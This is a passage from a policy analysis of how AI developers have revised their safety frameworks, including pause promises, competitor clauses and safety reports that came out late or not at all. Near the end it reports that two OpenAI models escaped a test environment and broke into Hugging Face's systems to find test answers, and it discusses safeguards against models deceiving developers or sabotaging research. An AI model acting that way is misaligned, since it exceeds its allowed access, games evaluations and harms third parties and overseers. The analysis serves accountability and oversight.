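xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the scoring was under way, so Stelling and colleagues could see what the revisions did to the scores. Both companies had replaced some firm commitments with discretionary ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, had said that it "will" update its safety case, the argument that a model is acceptably safe, and now said that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". The researchers lowered both companies' scores on several criteria and found no clear justification for the changes.

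Their list covers only the changes for the worse. Zhu examined the same two revisions and counted 17 weakened promises in each, but also found that Google DeepMind had strengthened or added 15 and xAI 17. Both studies can be right, because a framework may strengthen or add as many promises as it weakens and still become less precise where precision matters most.

Stelling and colleagues caution that these losses may not be retreats. A company may have learned that its original promise was badly designed, or it may have improved its internal procedures while simplifying its public document. Without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell such a change from a retreat. The researchers contrast these revisions with Anthropic's in 2026, which came with a long public explanation. An explanation lets outsiders judge whether a change is a correction, but a fully explained change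 can still be a retreat. A developer could explain, for example, that it was dropping a sound promise because the promise had become expensive.

### The AI Safety Index and the evidence on practice

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence was public, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

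The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and its panel includes several prominent researchers who share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. Anyone can still check the finding about pauses against the published frameworks, but the panel's opinion that the changes harmed the whole industry is harder to verify.

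The institute's grades are more mixed than that finding suggests. The table compares these grades for the five companies with published frameworks with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which appeared seven months earlier. The safety framework grades assess what companies promise, and the risk assessment grades cover the tests they have carried out on their leading models.

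| Developer | Frameworks, Dec 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 | Risk assessment, Dec 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | D- |

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in the same period that its framework grade rose. Meta's grade rose too, although the panel criticised the company for the same kind of retreat. This fits Zhu's finding that developers add promises while loosening old ones. Reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions, thresholds and arrangements for outside review, so a framework can describe risks more thoroughly while committing the company less firmly to what it will do when it finds them.

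Anthropic's grade for risk assessment, however, fell from B to C+, as did OpenAI's. Of the evidence here, these grades come closest to showing that companies did less in practice, but they may have fallen for other reasons. Two of the eight original reviewers had left the panel and one new member had joined. The models had also become more capable, so the reviewers may have expected more of the companies than in 2025. And because the institute relies on what companies disclose, it can't always distinguish a company that tests less from one that publishes less. xAI, for example, answered the previous survey but not the 2026 one.

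Human uplift trials give a more specific indication. They measure whether people with access to a model get better at a dangerous task than people without it. The 2025 index listed the lack of such a trial in Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment among the company's "areas of deterioration". The Future of Life Institute reported that by the summer of 2026, none of the nine companies had run one on the leading model that the index examined. A company might reasonably skip the trial if it already treats the model as dangerous and has applied the safeguards that a bad result would require. But the reason for skipping it doesn't affect the baseline. A law requiring uplift trials for every leading model would now impose their full cost on all nine companies, including any that used to run them voluntarily.

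## Rewritten promises on pauses, risk categories and rivals' conduct

Most public argument about weakened commitments has been about a few revisions. OpenAI stopped tracking certain risks, Anthropic withdrew an implied promise to pause, and both wrote competitor clauses, which make a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

### What OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI issued version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025, and announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules again. The first version, from 2023, had four tracked categories, the risks for which OpenAI tests its major models and prepares safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three. The table shows where each risk went. (Version 1 treated biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as one category.)

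| Risk | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; long unsupervised action and self-replication are research categories |

A research category is a risk that OpenAI studies without setting a capability threshold that would delay a release. OpenAI said it moved nuclear and radiological weapons there because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. If a model turns out to have capabilities in this area, OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

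OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It also wrote that many of persuasion's dangers need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of influence operations.

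OpenAI now addresses persuasion in another document, but without the original promise to hold back a model that proved too persuasive. The ban and the investigations deal with what users do after a release and would not stop the release itself. OpenAI promises to publish evaluations for each tracked category, and because persuasion is no longer one, it no longer promises to publish any for persuasion. OpenAI therefore rewrote its promise, but it is less clear whether it also does less in practice, since it wrote that it continues to study how persuasive its models are. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework, so at least one competitor thought the risk was severe enough to track.

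OpenAI also dropped the two lower risk levels, Low and Medium, because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That reason is only partly convincing, because Medium marked the limit of acceptable risk in the first version: OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. Now OpenAI may release a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The rules are similar in that both allow the release of a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough, so the change is mostly a correction. But outsiders lost an early warning, since they can no longer see a model's published rating rise from Low to Medium before it reaches a level that requires anything of OpenAI.

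The revision also added a Safeguards Report, in which OpenAI describes each planned protection, how well it works and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the report before advising OpenAI's leadership on a release.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Version 2 also has a short section on "marginal risk", the risk that one developer's model adds to what other models already cause. Another developer might release a system with High or Critical capability and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI could then require less of itself in the same area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the revision, sets out four conditions. OpenAI would have to:

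- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed
- publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

OpenAI adds in the framework itself that it would share information to support its claim to be more protective, and that the purpose is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

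The worse a rival behaves, the more easily OpenAI can meet the conditions on overall risk and on staying more protective. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates 100 units of risk a year, and OpenAI's model creates 1 unit with full safeguards and 3 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards triples OpenAI's contribution but raises the total only from 101 to 103, which OpenAI could fairly describe as no meaningful increase. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any protection is "more protective". Public acknowledgement is the condition most likely to restrain OpenAI, because it applies however reckless the rival is and customers and regulators would hear of the change.

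Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. If the group finds the safeguards sufficient partly because a competitor has already raised the risk, that doesn't count as adjusting OpenAI's requirements, so the group doesn't have to meet the four conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may summarise or redact it.

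Adding the clause rewrote the promise without changing any test or removing any safeguard in April 2025, so measuring that month's practice would have shown no difference.

### The narrowing of Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its ASL-3 Security Standard is a set of protections against the theft of model weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders that Anthropic explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covers were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees whom a foreign government has recruited or coerced. On 14 May, in version 2.2 of its policy, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) describes this in its public list of revisions as a minor change to a footnote.

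Anthropic argues that the dangers the standard addresses don't depend much on insiders. For biological and chemical weapons, it worries about large numbers of people using a model without its protections, and it thinks a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) is more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so in Anthropic's view they barely change the risk. For models that do AI research, it worries about sabotage by the model, which involves no theft.

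The reasoning on research models is sound within its limits, but it has a gap when it comes to weapons. If an insider stole the weights and published them, that single theft would give everyone an unprotected copy.

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the ASL-3 standard. A company about to apply a standard for the first time has good reason to correct mistakes in it, but also a motive to delete anything it hasn't managed to build. The timing fits both explanations, so the change could be a corrected promise or a rewritten one. It would be evidence that Anthropic reduced its protections in practice only if the company already had defences against these insiders and removed them, and nothing in its account suggests that. If a law required such defences, Anthropic would have to pay the full cost of building them, although a reader of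 the policy in April 2025 would have assumed that most of the work was already under way.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of the implied pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Readers took this to mean that the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, although the sentence did not contain the word "pause".

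Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic now lists its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that a developer that paused alone would let less careful ones take the lead.

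Anthropic now lists stronger security among its recommendations. Security Level 4, on a scale for protecting model weights from the American research institute RAND, is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic had presented security of roughly this strength as something it would provide itself once its models became capable enough, though GovAI notes that it never clearly defined the standard. In its own plans, Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and, for models that can automate AI research, to fund ambitious security research.

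Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy in the same revision. GovAI found no explanation in the new text and guessed that Anthropic no longer considered these risks likely to lead to catastrophe. OpenAI had demoted the same two risks ten months earlier and explained why. Without a stated reason, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it was correcting its policy or weakening it.

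A less noticed change concerned AI research. The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This document would identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and stopped promising the affirmative case.

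Anthropic rewrote the promise when it was about to become binding, which looks bad, but the company continued similar work under another name. It had published a report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February even though, by its own assessment, the policy did not require an affirmative case. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some of the same material.

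### The earlier escape clause and GovAI's reading

Anthropic's old promise was always conditional. In the 2023 version, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor were developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It said it would then make the case to the US government for regulation.

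GovAI concludes from this that Anthropic's promise was already conditional before version 3.0, and that the new version changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and has promised to raise them only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. GovAI also found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

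The next table shows how the two sets of rules apply to the safeguards Anthropic would need, beyond its ASL-3 protections, for a much more capable model.

| What Anthropic can establish about rivals | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is reaching the same capability without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Has no duty to add stronger ones |
| All rivals at that level have strong safeguards | Must have stronger safeguards | Must match or exceed theirs, delaying if necessary |
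| No rival is close | Must have stronger safeguards | Must make a strong case for safety, delaying if necessary |
| Too little to tell | Must have stronger safeguards | Has no duty to add stronger ones |

In three of the four situations, the old and new rules lead to roughly similar results. They differ most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, and it warns that "in many cases" it won't have enough information to decide which situation it is in. Without that information, a developer will usually stay strict if it needs evidence before it may relax, but will usually keep its current practices if it needs evidence before it must tighten.

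Under the five-way classification, the withdrawal is a rewritten promise with no immediate reduction in practice. Its effect on a cost estimate depends on what a law would require. A mandate for ASL-3 protections would cost Anthropic no more after the revision than before it. But a mandate for Security Level 4 would look more expensive to an analyst who treated published promises as the baseline. In January 2026, that analyst would have counted much of the required security as work Anthropic was going to do anyway. After 24 February, the analyst would have had to count it as a cost of the law, although Anthropic's actual security had not changed.

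### The three competitor scenarios

The conditional promises are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), quoted here from version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Two of the appendix's three scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has built such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

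If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection. Here too, it promises to delay until it can do so.

The remaining scenario covers models of any capability. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but it doesn't promise to delay anything.

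None of the appendix's scenarios requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival. A single competitor with weak safeguards releases Anthropic from the duty to match the others, and the duty that applies when Anthropic leads ends once it loses that lead. A delay would hurt Anthropic most in such a race, so the appendix mainly requires caution when a delay would do less harm to the company.

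Anthropic has revised its definition of "highly capable" twice since February. In version 3.0, a model had to compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the overall pace of AI progress, not the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold further by excluding cases where AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a level trend does not show. The change also makes the promises in the appendix apply later.

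Even so, within months Anthropic stated in a stock market filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

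The appendix refers to models that Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop", and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the promises to delay already apply. They would also need to know what Anthropic believes about its competitors, and Anthropic has to base that on whatever information those competitors release.

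Anthropic is free to do more than the appendix requires. In version 3.1 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and described this as a clarification. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Withdrawing a promise to pause evidently did not stop the company from choosing a delay, but a developer can also choose to end a voluntary delay.

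### Critics who relied on the promise, and defenders of candour

Zvi complains that people had made important decisions based on Anthropic's promises. He objects partly to how the company presented them. The escape clause was in a footnote, and GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. This is also why some critics now trust the replacement commitments less.

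GovAI's first reaction to the revision was negative, and it still sees a real loss. Anthropic would have attracted intense scrutiny if it had released a model without adequate safeguards while the promise was in force. A pause would also have been a believable signal of serious danger because it was expensive, and it might have pushed governments to act. If Anthropic instead called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified a release, that would not have the same effect. GovAI also worries that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

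GovAI nonetheless thought it better for Anthropic to drop the promise and explain why, because the company was unlikely to pause in any case. It considered two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, but it would then have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

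The disagreement depends on how likely a pause was. If Anthropic would never have paused, the promise protected nobody, and deleting it only stopped people from relying on it. If there was, say, a one-in-five chance of a pause, both sides have a point, because the promise was worth something to the public but misled anyone who took it as certain. GovAI concedes that its argument is weaker on another point. To be candid, Anthropic had to stop promising what it would not do, but it could have promised more in its place. GovAI suggests that it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

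The cost of a legal duty to pause also depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause voluntarily. An analyst who believed the company's promise in 2025 would have expected the duty to add almost no cost. On GovAI's view, the duty would always have been expensive because the company was never likely to pause voluntarily, and the revision only revealed that cost.

GovAI also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In an essay published in November 2026, its chief executive still rejected a pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Ortutay, the proposal would stop developers from training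 or releasing a model above certain capability levels unless its protections had improved to match. This is close to Anthropic's old promise, but would bind every developer.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the number from its first threshold for cyberattacks. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached this threshold if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Under the new version, a model reaches it by helping with such attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The new wording is closer to what matters, because a small saving on a devastating attack could do more harm than a tenfold saving on a trivial one. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on Google DeepMind's estimate of the harm, whereas they could at least try to measure a tenfold saving.

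xAI's clearest change made its promise stronger. The company's first framework, a draft from February 2025, applied only to future models that it was not yet developing. In August it committed to specific limits, including the one on dishonest answers that it exceeded a week later when it released a coding model. An analyst would have had to check both the text and the release to see that xAI had strengthened its promise and then broken it.

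Meta's 2026 revision mainly added commitments. Its one prominent retreat was to replace a promise not to release high-risk models with a promise to release them only with mitigations. This change is smaller than it sounds, because under the old framework Meta was already supposed to add mitigations until the risk fell to "moderate", and could then release the model. The new wording removes the fixed level that the risk had to reach before release.

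In May 2026, in one of its smaller revisions that year, Anthropic made its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons narrower in one respect and broader in another. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The new one requires a more capable model, one that can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. But it also includes weapons with the potential for damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old threshold concerned weapons whose potential damage was "far beyond" that. A model could therefore cross either version without crossing the other.

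### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitor clauses work in opposite directions. OpenAI may lower its initial requirement if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic starts with a more modest plan and must raise it if rivals are careful or far behind. Both companies have put in writing that their future safeguards depend on what other developers do, and both say they want to avoid a "race to the bottom".

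The clauses are good evidence that developers are free to do less, but more limited evidence that they will, because a company permitted to lower its safeguards may not plan to. OpenAI's conditions might also discourage it from lowering them openly, and Anthropic's clause can raise standards as well as lower them. Still, the companies evidently expected that a rival's conduct could matter enough to need a rule.

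Anthropic committed to disclosing more than OpenAI did. If it considers the risk from AI across the industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects board members, must also approve the report. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent step when its Safety Advisory Group takes rivals' models into account in an ordinary release.

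Competitor clauses make a projected baseline harder to calculate, because an analyst can no longer forecast each developer separately. Suppose three companies each spend 90 a year on safeguards, and a law would require 100. If one stops spending and the other two stay at 90, the law's annual cost rises from 30 to 120. If the other two respond by cutting their spending to 60 each, it rises to 180, and the extra 60 comes from companies that would have kept spending 90 if their rival had.

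A law that bound all three companies would prevent the first cut, so the other two would have no reason to make theirs. If it exempted the careless company, it would still hold the other two at 100 in exactly the situation where they had reserved the right to do less.

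## Safety reports published late or not at all

A developer can break a promise, or keep it late, without changing its wording. Most complaints about this concern model cards and system cards, the safety reports that developers usually publish with a new model. One concerns safeguards that OpenAI's framework appeared to require.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the missing model card appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. In Seoul, Google and the other signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, took part in testing.

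Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. An expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page document "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It treated the March release as a preview and said that a detailed technical report would follow once the final version was generally available. That report appeared in late June, about three months after the public got access. The model's preview status explains the wait for the technical report, but not the 22-day delay in publishing the model card.

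In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Fortune). They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Under those rules, the model card would clearly have been late.

The lawmakers also complained that Google would not confirm whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google replied that the institute had. But Google had told Time magazine that it shared the model with the institute only after the March release, so at least some of the outside testing was late, as well as the safety report.

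### GPT-4.1 and the models that promises cover

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card. A spokesperson said "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. But GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models, particularly at programming, and a month later OpenAI added it to ChatGPT for paying subscribers.

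Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on which models its promises covered. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the White House pledges of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. OpenAI's revised framework, dated the day after GPT-4.1's release, covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with updates that are unexpectedly more capable. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. The framework promises to publish results only for "major deployments" and sets no deadline.

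If GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, OpenAI probably complied with the wording of these promises. But it departed from its usual practice of publishing a card with each release, so outsiders did not know how much testing GPT-4.1 had gone through. Google could not as easily argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not a frontier model, since it had advertised the model as better than its competitors' models.

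### xAI's framework and Grok 4

The Seoul signatories' frameworks were due at the Paris summit in February 2025, but that month xAI published only a draft, consisting largely of placeholders. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company then missed the 10 May deadline it had set itself for the final version. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after that deadline and about six months after the summit. In February 2025, the Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and Mistral, had not met every part of their Seoul commitments.

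In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card. It still had not published one by 17 July, when Nolan (2025) described the omission in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. According to KnowTechie, the company said it had run "dangerous capability evaluations" but did not release the results.

If xAI had already done the tests, it saved very little money by not publishing them. It might have given documentation a low priority, disliked the results, or tested less than the phrase suggests. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including no data on whether its models could do AI research. They also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. These gaps make limited testing a more plausible explanation at xAI than it would be at Google.

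### What a late report saves

A short model card is cheap to write. If two employees, each costing €200,000 a year, work on one for three weeks, it costs about €23,000. But if the developer holds back a finished model for 22 days, which is how late Google's card was, the wait costs about €2.8 million, using the earlier example's investment of €457 million and 10% annual cost of capital. That is over a hundred times the cost of writing the card, before counting any lost sales.

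Most of that burden is avoidable. A developer that drafts the report while it runs its tests can publish on launch day without delaying the launch. A law requiring punctual reports might therefore be burdensome for the first model a developer releases unprepared, but much less so for later ones.

The tests are harder to speed up. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside testers had with various models before release. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. METR had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5 and three weeks to evaluate GPT-5. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to formally assess that model because the experiments would have taken too long. Under the European Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations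 of severe risks. A developer that gave testers 20 working days instead of three would have to release its model more than three weeks later, unless it could start the testing earlier.

If a report is missing, the developer may have tested the model but not written up the results, may still be testing it, or may not have tested it at all. Only the last lowers the baseline for testing, so a late report is weak evidence that a developer has cut its safety work.

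In March 2025, Google had a model ready to launch but no model card to publish with it. It kept the launch date and published the card late, which is evidence of what a developer does when keeping a promise would delay a launch. The vague definition of deployment may have made that choice easier, since Google could say it was breaking no promise. But if a company will not wait three weeks for a six-page document, there is less reason to expect it to wait for longer and more expensive tests.

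### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and published its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the same day. Critics drew on the report for their complaint. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first it had treated this way, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

For a model at this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse by customers. It also requires safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from, for example, deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and had therefore violated SB 53, which requires the company to follow its own framework.

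OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

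The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in a column of the framework that describes risks. The neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards are meant to address the risk described beside them, and that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't pose that risk. Another table in the framework gives this reading some support, because it calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category.

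However, the framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to argue that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made its point about autonomy in a Safeguards Report, where the Safety Advisory Group could examine it, instead of using it as a reason not to need one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published when the framework was new, noted that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger such safeguards and mentioned no exception. The critics have the better reading of the text, but a court might not agree.

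OpenAI's factual claim is also uncertain. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to assume that the model lacked autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the model could have worked without direction.

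OpenAI had done safety work on the model, including more than 3,500 hours of adversarial testing on one of its safeguards against misuse. It also monitored users' conversations and required some users to verify their identity. Its protections for internal use were weaker. It monitored employees' use only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report".

If the critics are right, OpenAI promised safeguards it had not finished building, and a baseline taken from its framework would be too high. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

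The dispute reopened in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

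Several experts thought the models might even have reached the "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Johnston conceded that the wording was open to argument here too. One route to the threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have been severe enough.

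### Scores on the White House pledges

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong, so they don't show how well companies usually keep their promises. Wang and colleagues instead scored all sixteen companies that had signed the White House pledges by the end of 2024. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

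OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was about 53%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company scored above 66.7%, and the average would be only 21% even if the other five had all scored that high. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which averaged 34%, with eight companies scoring zero.

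A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight pledges was to publish information. A company might protect its weights well without publishing how, since the details could help a thief. That explanation is less convincing for rewards to outsiders, because a company that offers them has good reason to advertise them.

The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that make neither passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Since the study covers a single date, it can't show whether companies were doing more or less than before. It does show that public documents alone are a poor basis for estimating current practice, because they lacked adequate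 evidence of about half of the promised work.

### Punctuality since January 2026

California's requirement to publish safety reports took effect on 1 January 2026. If it made reports more punctual, most of the late ones should date from before then. The table compares releases from both periods.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
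| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 17 July | |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 12 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | None of its own at launch | 7 days to the next model's card |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None |
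| Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | No model card at launch | |

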